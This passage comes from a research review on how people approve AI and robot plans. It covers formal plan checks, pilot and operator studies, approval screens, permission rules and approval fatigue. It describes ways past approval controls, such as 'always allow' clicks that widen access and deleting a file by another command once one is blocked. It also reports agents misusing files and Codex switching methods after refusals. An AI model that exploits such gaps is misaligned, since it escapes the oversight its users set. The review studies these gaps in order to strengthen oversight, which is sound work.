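With a threshold of 0.1, the software would clear all three. The third route gets the best score only because it is longer, so an operator could improve a doubtful route's score by adding a harmless loop over a park. Kohaut and colleagues recognise that long journeys can offset bad stretches, and suggest a second threshold for individual stretches. This would catch the point at 0.5, but not a route with a hundred points at 0.04 each, which could pass a limit of 0.05 everywhere and still be almost certain to break a rule somewhere if the violations were independent. An approver who wants to know whether the drone will break any rule needs the chance of at least one violation,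 with shared map errors taken into account.

The spacing of the points also matters. In one example, the software samples a square kilometre on a 25 by 25 grid, so neighbouring points are about 40 metres apart. The permitted strip along a minor road extends only 5 metres to either side. A route could therefore go from one permitted point to the next across ground that the software never examined.

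In the same example, the software rejected a daytime flight by a pilot with a standard licence. It then tried other settings and found that a special licence would bring the route below the threshold. Under the rules written for the example, a pilot with a special licence does not have to keep the drone in sight by day. The change makes the flight more likely to be legal but no safer for the people underneath, so an approver should ask which rule stopped applying.

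### Checking the instructions themselves

A plan can also have gaps that estimating probabilities would not reveal, such as a task with no instruction for what to do if it fails. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School developed a way to find such gaps in missions for uncrewed vehicles at sea. They write a mission as a series of tasks, such as searching one area, taking samples in another and meeting a second vessel. Each task has three possible outcomes, and the plan must specify what follows each one. They attach ethical constraints to individual tasks, including what the vehicle is allowed to do, what it must not do and when a person must intervene.

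The check relies on an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines what a mission can contain and how the parts relate. Software uses it to confirm that the mission definition is complete, including any ethical constraints it needs. The researchers compare this to the way senior officers review orders before an operation, which slightly overstates what the software can do. An officer might notice that the search area lies across a ferry route, while the software can confirm only that the plan names an area and attaches the required constraints to it. The researchers also insist that nothing may alter the meaning of the mission between approval and execution.

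Most people who use robots will not write their instructions in a formal vocabulary. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, have language models do it for farmers, who describe a job in ordinary English. The system works in four steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude writes a plan for the robot.
2. Claude separately turns the farmer's words into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for the order in which things must happen, without seeing the plan.
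3. OpenAI's GPT-5 looks at sample sequences that satisfy the formula and judges whether they match what the farmer asked for.
4. SPIN, a conventional model checker, searches all possible runs of the plan for one that violates the formula.

For example, a farmer might tell the robot to go to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature, then take a carbon dioxide reading if it is below 30°C or a thermal picture if it isn't. The formula contains these steps in order, with both branches. If SPIN finds a run that does something else, Claude has to rewrite the plan. SPIN checks every possible run, so its result is a yes or no rather than a percentage.

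Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each. They counted an attempt as successful if the models agreed, SPIN verified the plan and the result matched the user's intent. Eleven missions succeeded every time, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. The two missions with the lowest success rates, 40 per cent each, had vaguely worded instructions, such as a "low" reading instead of a number of degrees.

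The check caught real ambiguities. One instruction asked for two carbon dioxide readings of two neighbouring trees, which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and Claude corrected the formula. Zuzuárregui and Carpin call this stage "approval", but no person approved anything in their experiments. The system allows a person to replace GPT-5, and someone who knows the farm would probably judge the sample sequences better.

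Claude wrote the plan and the formula in separate tasks, which prevents one from being copied from the other. But the same model may misread a sentence the same way twice, and SPIN would then find that the plan and the formula agree. As with the blocked detour, a second reading adds little protection against a mistake that affects both readings.

One farmer asked the robot to plant a row 300 feet long in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions. The robot could not have planted the row without leaving the field, yet what appears to be the same mission scored 100 per cent. SPIN had verified the order of the tasks, but the formula did not require the robot to stay inside the field.

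Zuzuárregui and Carpin report this case themselves and call for general constraints that would apply to every mission. Their version of temporal logic has no operator for "always", but "inside the field until the job is finished" would express the same limit. The model of the plan would then have to include the robot's position as well as its tasks. People could write such limits once for the whole farm, which seems more reliable than relying on a language model to produce them each time.

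### Rehearsal on a digital twin

Engineers can also test the actual commands on a digital twin, a detailed software replica of the machine. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes that Claude had helped plan, and engineers tested the commands on a digital twin of the rover before sending them. This test does not depend on how the language model arrived at the route. If a command would exceed a limit that the replica includes, the engineers can see it and change the route before the rover moves.

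The replica needs an accurate model of the ground as well as of the rover, and tests on Earth can be misleading. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, describe tests of wheels on soil aboard aircraft flying parabolas, which briefly reduce gravity. The wheels had less grip and sank deeper than in ground tests with the same load on the wheel. Lower gravity also changes how the soil behaves, so engineers who lighten a test rover on Earth to its Martian weight may still overestimate its traction. Wang and colleagues recommend going from simulation to ground tests to space, then using data from the real machine to find errors and repeat the tests. Perseverance had been driving on Mars for almost five years by then, so its engineers could compare the replica with real drives, a record that a new rover would lack.

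A twin of the waste-store rover would have a simpler problem if its map were out of date. If its engineers built it from Friday's map, it could complete all 1,024 simulated patrols without touching anything, even if Monday's delivery was standing in aisle 3 of the real store.

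## How well do people judge the plans they are asked to approve?

A supervisor who watched Monday's delivery arrive could catch the error in the twin's map, but only if she thinks of the delivery when she reads the approval request. Experiments with pilots, online workers and volunteers have tested how often people notice such errors, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Pilots and their automation

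Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. The automation needed a pilot's consent before it acted on a clearance. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or step in. The researchers also varied the time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

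Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself was wrong. It might be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft, or it might break a regulation or another restriction on the flight. In an implementation conflict, the clearance was fine, but the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or carried it out in an unexpected way.

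Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

The reason seems to be how pilots check the automation. According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from a general scan of their instruments. Instead, they work out what the automation should do and look for the indications that would confirm it. This check can reveal that the automation has done less than it should, because something they expected is missing. But if the automation does everything they expected and something else as well, they find the indications they were looking for and stop looking.

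Some flight management computers delete all the altitude restrictions on a descent when the pilot changes the landing runway, because the old restrictions may no longer apply. The pilot confirms that the computer has accepted the new runway, but she has no particular reason to check that the restrictions are still there, because she didn't touch them.

The display may not help her, because the computer holds far more information than its screen can show at once. She would have to realise that she needed a certain page and remember where to find it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

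Mistakes of this kind can be fatal. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in the wrong mode, so it treated the entry as a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

The rover's supervisor could make the same mistake as the pilots when she sends a plan back. Suppose she asks for aisle 4 first, and the planner also drops a speed limit near the loading door because someone had attached it to the old route. She checks that aisle 4 now comes first and approves the plan. The comparison of two plans described earlier would protect her only if it listed every difference, including those she hadn't asked for. Software can easily produce this list because it has both plans.

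### Choosing between an agent's plans

Other experiments have tested whether a better explanation helps people judge a plan. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants played an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second. The simplest display showed only the basic plans. A fuller version added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or sensor coverage, and the fullest also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect speed.

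Each participant completed eight missions with each version. In three of the eight, the agent recommended the wrong plan because it had not accounted for outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted. The operator had received that information in two of four messages. The task therefore resembled that of the supervisor, who has to connect a delivery she remembers with a line about a map.

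*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews evidence that operators performed better as the display gave them more information, without a heavier workload or slower decisions. When the agent's first plan was right, operators accepted it about 76 per cent of the time with the basic display, 87 per cent with reasons and 89 per cent with reasons and uncertainty. Most of this improvement came from adding the reasons.

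These percentages don't measure how well operators caught bad plans. An operator who always chose the first plan would have scored 100 per cent on this measure and still chosen the wrong plan in three missions out of eight. An approval step is useful mainly in missions where the operator should refuse, so a study should report those separately.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar experiment in which participants defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. Showing participants the agent's reasons and uncertainty again improved their performance without significantly increasing their workload, and their trust better matched the agent's reliability. This time they took longer to decide, a delay that would matter in battle but hardly at all when someone is approving a plan at the rover's dock.

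The results for trust are inconsistent. According to Bhaskara, trust rose in the 2016 experiment only when the display included uncertainty. In the two studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose with transparency, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues warn that showing uncertainty may reduce trust, which is appropriate if the plan is doubtful.

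More information can also make decisions worse, as it did in two of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed. In one experiment, an agent advised a convoy to change its route because of dense fog. Adding the time of the fog report seemed to confuse people, perhaps because they then had to decide whether an hour-old report still mattered. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. But some studies have found that it didn't help, or that it made decisions worse because people became more inclined to agree with the advice.

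The kind of information seems to matter too. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time recommended one of two vehicles. People decided more accurately when they could see how it had reached its recommendation, but not when they could see how confident it was. A likely reason is that people can compare an explanation with what they already know. The supervisor can question "aisle 3 has a leaking drum" if she saw a crew remove the drum, but she can do little with "82 per cent confident".

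### Trusting a plausible plan

The operators in these experiments had two plans to compare, but an approver often has only one, and it may look sensible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this situation with 248 people recruited online and an agent built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had faults.

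Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise each step as the agent worked, some could do both and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table shows only the 63 who could do neither, so their answers and results both concern the agent's original plans.

| Task | The agent's plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
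|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86 per cent of the faulty plans and 87 per cent of the correct ones, so their trust barely depended on whether a plan was correct.

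The faulty plan for the credit card task usually worked anyway, so people who expected a correct result were usually right, even though He and colleagues scored their trust as misplaced. The currency task is much clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule, and 89 per cent of people still trusted the plan.

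The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The plan was correct, so even a perfect judge of plans would have approved it, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervising each step let people reject the itinerary, which significantly raised the success rate, from 6 to 23 per cent, though most supervised trips still went wrong.

Letting people edit the plans made them slightly worse on average. Editing raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, but people also changed plans that needed no changes. The correct plan for the alarms got worse by the most. Without supervision, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time as the agent wrote it and 75 per cent of the time after people had the chance to edit it.

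Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and supervise had the highest rate of correct results, at 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for those who could do neither. The difference was not statistically significant, and taking part in both stages was more mentally demanding. Involvement did not help people judge when to trust the agent, although He and colleagues had expected it to.

GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared, and current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about trust may hold for longer, because a better model can still write a plausible plan that contains a mistake, and people who have seen many good plans may be less likely to look for mistakes. Two experiments from 2026 tried to help people judge an agent's work by changing what happens just before they decide.

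### Questions that slow people down

Surgeons and pilots use checklists partly to make themselves stop and think before they continue. Designers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried them on AI plans in an experiment with 214 people. An AI system produced a plan and a draft for the participants' writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before reading the draft.

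One group answered questions about what the plan assumed. A second answered questions about how the outcome would change if an important step were different. A third answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered neither.

The questions about assumptions worked best. They reduced overreliance, meaning people accepted fewer flawed outputs, without adding mental effort. Asking both sets of questions could be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organisation that chose its approval form by staff preference might choose the wrong one.

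A better question for the rover's supervisor would be "What assumptions is this plan based on?" If she has to answer in her own words, she may think of Monday's delivery. If the only question on the form is what would happen if the rover skipped aisle 4, she could give an excellent answer without ever thinking about the map.

However, participants answered the questions after the system had written the draft, so they were judging finished work, whereas a supervisor approves a mission before it starts. Rewriting a bad draft takes a few minutes, but a supervisor who notices the mistake after the patrol may already have a rover stuck between the drums. A question may also stop working after someone has answered it every morning for a year.

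### Four approval screens

Asking people about assumptions cannot help if they lack the facts to answer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in approval screens for software agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the user knows that the file contains the raw invoice rows.

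Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half the requests were legitimate and half were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
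| The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's instruction at the top, with the file's history and the details of the pending action below it. A sentence above the buttons described what the action would do, for example send the auditor an attachment drawn from raw invoice rows. The reviewer could check this description by opening the relevant events, which were highlighted. The screen did not state that the action broke the user's rule, so the reviewer still had to judge that.

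The last two screens gave people identical facts but arranged them differently. After adjusting for the type of task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the new arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. But only 20 people used each screen, and the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Unsafe approvals fell much more, from 55 to 33 per cent, as the screens added information. This suggests that many people had approved unsafe requests because they could not see what was wrong with them.

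The arrangement did not help when a violation depended on a link across several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files.

The sentence also creates a new risk, because people may believe it when it is wrong. It was always correct in this experiment, but in real use, software would have to produce it by tracking where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues tested such software separately on 120 unsafe actions. It flagged 107, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when a sentence of this kind is wrong, and that experiment would best show whether the screen is safe to rely on.

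Unsafe requests would also be much rarer at work. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe, and people behave as they did with the last screen. They would stop seven or eight of the unsafe requests but also refuse about 140 of the 990 legitimate ones. Few employers would tolerate that for long, so reviewers would probably start approving more requests, including more of the unsafe ones.

### Is this automation bias?

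Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated proposal without enough checking, may explain why some people trusted a currency plan that could not work. The experiments also contain evidence for several other reasons people approve bad plans.

Researchers can't show that automation caused a bad decision unless they know what the person would have decided without it. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and others, which found that people often followed an AI system's wrong suggestion when they would have chosen better alone. That is strong evidence of automation bias in simple decisions. The experiments on pilots, everyday plans and approval screens had no comparable group working without the automation, so some participants might have made the same mistakes without it.

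The pilots' results are particularly hard to explain by excessive trust in the automation. Olson (1999) reports in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* that pilots with low trust in the automation were worse at detecting conflicts. If excessive trust were the main problem, they should have been better. Low trust may go with a poor understanding of the system, which would make it harder to predict what the automation will do. Pilots with high trust in air traffic controllers also did worse, so some of them may have relied too much on the person who sent the clearance.

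Of the 121 people who could edit everyday plans, 104 changed at least one. Many made unnecessary changes and overlooked the step that needed splitting, which suggests that they did not understand how the agent would carry out their instructions. Telling them to be more sceptical might have led to more bad edits.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. A question about assumptions might help a supervisor who knows about the delivery but has not thought of it. If she was on holiday on Monday, she needs someone to tell her about the delivery. If she does not realise that changing one aisle can change another limit, she needs training or a complete list of changes. If she has only two minutes before the patrol leaves, she needs more time.

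### From experiments to real missions

These studies measured quite different things, and only one tested professionals on their own kind of equipment.

| Study | Who took part | What they judged | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and Sarter | 30 Boeing 757 pilots | Clearances and how the automation carried them out | Whether pilots noticed conflicts and stepped in |
| Mercado and colleagues | People playing a vehicle operator | Two plans for each mission | Correct choices, trust, workload and time |
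| He and colleagues | 248 online workers | Plans for everyday tasks | Stated trust, quality of the plan and final result |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 people doing writing tasks | An AI plan and draft | Overreliance, changes of mind and mental effort |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | An agent's next action | Unsafe and legitimate approvals, understanding and time |

The pilots' results show that expertise does not guarantee good approval decisions, but the pilots were not compared with novices, so it is unknown how much their expertise helped. In the study by He and colleagues, people who reported more general experience with digital assistants were no better at judging plans and slightly worse at judging whether the final result was correct.

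The experiments also left out part of an approver's job. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates each chose vehicles for 150 missions, but the mission descriptions did not affect which choice was right, so the students could not practise deciding whether a mission was worth doing. Most of the other participants could only choose from what was on the screen, whereas the rover's supervisor can telephone a colleague or have someone walk the aisles before she decides.

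The supervisor also has more at stake than the participants in these studies. He and colleagues paid theirs a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were unpaid. A supervisor who knows the technician by name may read more carefully than the participants did, and she does not have to decide in 33 seconds.

On the other hand, mistakes were common in the experiments, so participants had good reason to keep looking for them. Every descent contained a conflict, the vehicle agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, and half the everyday plans and approval requests were bad. The supervisor might see one seriously mistaken plan in six months of sound ones, so the experiments could easily overstate how many mistakes she would catch. Repeated requests also wear down attention, an effect that short experiments can hardly measure.

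None of these studies followed people who approved real robot missions as part of their ordinary work. The store could collect some evidence itself by occasionally giving a supervisor a plan with a deliberate mistake, with the rover locked so that her approval could not start it. The supervisors should know that tests happen, but not when. At one test a month, one supervisor would take 20 months to review 20 faulty plans. Even if she caught all 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, so the store would learn more quickly by combining the results of several supervisors.

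## How much should a single approval cover?

A supervisor who catches most of the mistakes in a rover's daily plan might catch far fewer if she had to approve each leg separately. With one ten-leg patrol every working day, she would make about 250 decisions a year if she approved whole plans and about 2,500 if she approved each leg. Approving each leg gives her more chances to stop something harmful, but she may also get used to approving without checking.

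### Four units of approval

The narrowest approval covers a single action, and the next covers a whole plan. An approval envelope covers any action within set limits. A standing rule covers a type of action on every future mission until someone changes the rule.

| Unit | What the supervisor sees | What the rover may do without asking | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The next leg, with the current camera image and battery level | Nothing beyond the leg she has just approved | Harm that builds up over several legs, and anything she approves out of habit |
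| Whole plan | All ten legs in order, before departure | The listed legs and their marked detours | Anything that depends on conditions the plan does not describe |
| Approval envelope | Limits on aisles, distance, time and battery | Take any route inside the limits | Bad choices inside the limits |
| Standing rules | A type of action, such as using the service aisle, with no particular patrol in view | Whatever the rules allow, on every later patrol | Cases nobody had in mind when writing the rule |

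A supervisor who approves each leg separately has the most recent information, but she may miss a problem that no single leg reveals. For example, eight detours might each seem reasonable but together leave the rover without enough battery to return. If she approves a whole plan, she can check the total battery use, but she cannot foresee that a box will fall into the aisle. If she approves an envelope, she does not have to predict the route, but the limits must rule out every route she would object to. Standing rules save her the most decisions, but she writes them knowing the least about each mission.

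Most software agents combine several units of approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 accepted written rules. Wang and colleagues treat this agreement among companies as large-scale validation of human involvement. The agreement is good evidence that companies find these methods practical, but it does not show how much harm they prevent.

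One click can also turn approval of a single action into a standing rule without much thought, because many agents put an "always allow" button beside the request. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks only widen what the agent may do, and they found no system with a principled way to narrow the limits again. If the supervisor clicks the button on a quiet Tuesday, when the rover asks to use the service aisle, the rover may still be using that aisle a month later during a shift change. If the rule had an expiry date, the rover would at least have to ask her again.

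### What a plan can show

Suppose a supervisor who reads the whole plan carefully catches 60 per cent of the harmful steps visible in it, such as a leg through the service aisle during the shift change. She can't catch harms that the plan doesn't show, such as the falling box. Suppose also that another supervisor approves each leg as it comes up. She is tired and catches only 20 per cent of harmful steps, but these can include ones that weren't visible in the plan.

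If *v* is the share of harmful steps visible in the plan, the first supervisor catches 0.6*v* of all harmful steps. The second, who is tired, catches 0.2 of them, so the first does better when *v* is more than one third. Out of 30 harmful steps, the second supervisor always catches 6, while the first catches about 11 if 18 are visible, 6 if 10 are visible and 3 if 5 are visible.

The threshold depends on how tired the second supervisor is. If she were rested and caught half of all harmful steps, plan review would do better only if more than five sixths of those steps were visible. Approving each leg might therefore make sense at a site with one short patrol a week, but it might not at a site with hundreds of legs a week.

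The two methods can also work together. Suppose 15 of the 30 harmful steps are visible in the plan, and the supervisor catches 9 of them when she reviews it. During the patrol, the rover asks her only about legs where something has changed since she approved the plan. If these few requests leave her alert enough to catch half of the other 15, she stops 16 or 17 in total. This works only if the rover detects the changes.

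When a mistake is caught also matters, but these totals don't measure it. A mistake caught in the plan can be fixed with a few minutes of replanning. If the supervisor catches it on leg 7, the rover has already driven six legs and may be a long way from the dock.

### One approval for a laboratory campaign

The AI agent that chose chemical measurements for Liu and colleagues worked inside an approval envelope, a set of limits on wells, objective, method and injections that the researcher approved on a single card. The software had already checked that the instrument could run the method, so the researcher did not have to judge a method that would fail. If the researcher had refused, the plan would have stayed a draft, which the agent could revise and resubmit.

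After the approval, the agent chose the order of the wells and which ones to repeat. Before each injection, the software checked four things against the approved limits:

- the campaign was still active
- the well was on the list and not already in the queue
- the budget had injections left
- the method matched the approved one

A separate program on the instrument's own computer checked that the instrument was free. The agent could not approve a campaign itself or send commands to the instrument by another route.

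The agent made 465 calls to its software tools, many of them only to read or analyse data, and the checks refused or deferred 12. Apart from the injection the agent requested too early, most were coordination problems, such as submitting a well that was already in the queue or competing with another session for the instrument. None involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection over budget. The campaign is therefore good evidence that one approval can replace many, but it provides little evidence of how well the limits would hold against an agent that tried to exceed them.

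The checks also covered only operations, not chemistry, so they could not have detected a dangerous experiment. People had prepared all the samples, and the worst the agent could probably have done within its limits was waste sample and instrument time. Giving the same freedom to an agent that mixed the chemicals itself would be much riskier.

Liu and colleagues found that the size of the budget could change how the agent worked. They replayed the measurements in simulated campaigns, where the agent received a well's data only after choosing that well. With a tight budget, it typically reached the best well around its seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it went through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st. They ran the larger budget only once, so the difference may have been chance. Still, an agent may use a limit that the approver meant only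 as a ceiling to decide how thorough to be. A rover allowed 90 minutes might likewise plan a longer patrol than one allowed 75.

### Do people's own rules protect them?

An envelope covers one mission, but standing rules could save a person from deciding the same thing every day. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

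One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and sending ten to the person. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
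|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among people who were asked to approve each action (95 per cent interval, 8 to 32 points). The gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the study could not establish whether they saved time overall. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

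The main reason is that people used the rules to put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to decide on most of the unrequested actions during the day, and they approved two thirds of these. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for actions involving private information. If all 35 had, the share of unrequested actions blocked would have risen from 40 to 54 per cent, the same as with automated review. This would not have stopped anything necessary, because both actions in that category were unrequested. But people wrote the rules without knowing which actions would come up that day, and "ask" may have looked like the cautious choice.

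Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. In the group that was asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted that call. Approvals that contradict people's earlier answers are a better sign of trouble. Before the day began, participants had said what they would want in a set of examples. When the assistant later asked the rule-writers about unrequested actions to which they had answered "never", they approved 24 of 56.

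The language model behind the automated review had sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, so a human approved every one that went ahead. These people saw fewer requests and had reason to refuse most of them, yet they refused no more often than people who saw all 18, at least in a session this short.

Yan's participants risked no real money or data, and those who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each. The four categories were also very broad, and someone who would hesitate to write "never" for all spending might write it for payments above $20. Narrower rules need software to recognise which actions they cover, and that software makes mistakes too. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools by their likely consequences, and a simulated "never" rule then missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped.

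### Approval fatigue

People who are asked for many approvals become less careful about giving them, which is called approval fatigue. A two-minute session is unlikely to produce it, so the evidence has to come from people who use agents regularly.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports cover 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not show what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

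Even a user who never tires of approval requests can allow more than they realize. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains. In another example, OpenAI's Codex asked to replace a word in one file and offered not to ask again about the editing command it was using. Accepting would have let it later edit quite different files without approval. Blocking a command can prevent too little, because an agent that may not use the usual delete command can often delete the file another way. Approvals are therefore safer when they name the effect, such as changing files in a certain folder, and the software enforces that limit whatever command the agent uses.

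Zhong and colleagues attribute the 80 cases to fatigue, because those users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. That is plausible, but a report that someone had switched off the requests does not show why. The collection also cannot show how dangerous it is to switch them off, because someone who reads a request and stops a bad deletion has no loss to report, and nobody knows how many agents run without asking and do no harm. The 80 reports are 28 per cent of the total. If people ran 28 per cent of all sessions without approval requests, those sessions would appear no more dangerous than the rest. If they ran only 10 per cent that way, those sessions would appear more than three times as likely as the rest to lead to a report.

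Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Forty-eight per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. But 77 per cent said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, so attention does not seem to fall equally for all types of request.

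This is the most direct evidence that users become less careful, but it relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and people may not notice how careless they have become. Approval rates are also inconclusive. Salerno and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93 per cent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code, but a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93 per cent of requests were harmless.

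For the same reason, they warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the software could propose a rule for the user to confirm. But a user who has stopped reading the requests may also confirm the rule without reading it. It would be safer to propose the rule at a quieter time, with a list of the past actions it would have covered.

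Accounts from OpenClaw users suggest that the timing of approval requests matters as well as their number. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using it. Users readily accepted limits they set before a run and records they read afterwards. One let the agent prepare outgoing messages freely under the rule "nothing sends without a human". Users resented having to answer questions during a run, particularly about steps they had already authorised. One user took the repeated requests as a sign of having set up the software wrongly rather than as a safeguard.

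The finding about timing comes from a close reading of only 40 excerpts from a large collection. A language model did most of the other coding, and one person may have written many of the posts. The posts describe annoyance rather than errors, and someone can resent a request and still read it properly. Neither the posts nor the survey can show how many harmful requests a tired person approves. To measure that, researchers would have to plant harmful requests in people's ordinary work over several months.

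### Amending the plan

A person who can only accept or refuse may approve a plan with a small fault because sending it back seems excessive. The rover's approval request therefore includes an "approve with changes" option, which lets the supervisor remove the service aisle and keep the rest of the patrol.

An amendment can also make clear what a refusal meant. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and used another method. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method respected the original objection. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach, since "do not open this password file" is much narrower than "do nothing that needs my password". If the supervisor refuses the service aisle because cleaners are working there, the planner might send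 the rover past the loading door, where the cleaners are also working. She would do better to change the limit to "stay away from the cleaners' area until ten", provided the map shows that area.

In He and colleagues' experiment on everyday plans, people who edited an agent's steps often spoiled correct plans. Changing a limit may be safer than rewriting steps, because the planner can then work out new steps that fit together. This is still a guess, because no one has compared the two.

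Any amendment also makes the earlier checks out of date. The software should repeat them, show the supervisor everything that changed and ask her to approve the new version. This takes longer than editing the record directly, as the laboratory researcher did to raise the injection limit, but it means the plan that runs is the one she approved.

### Reversibility and severity

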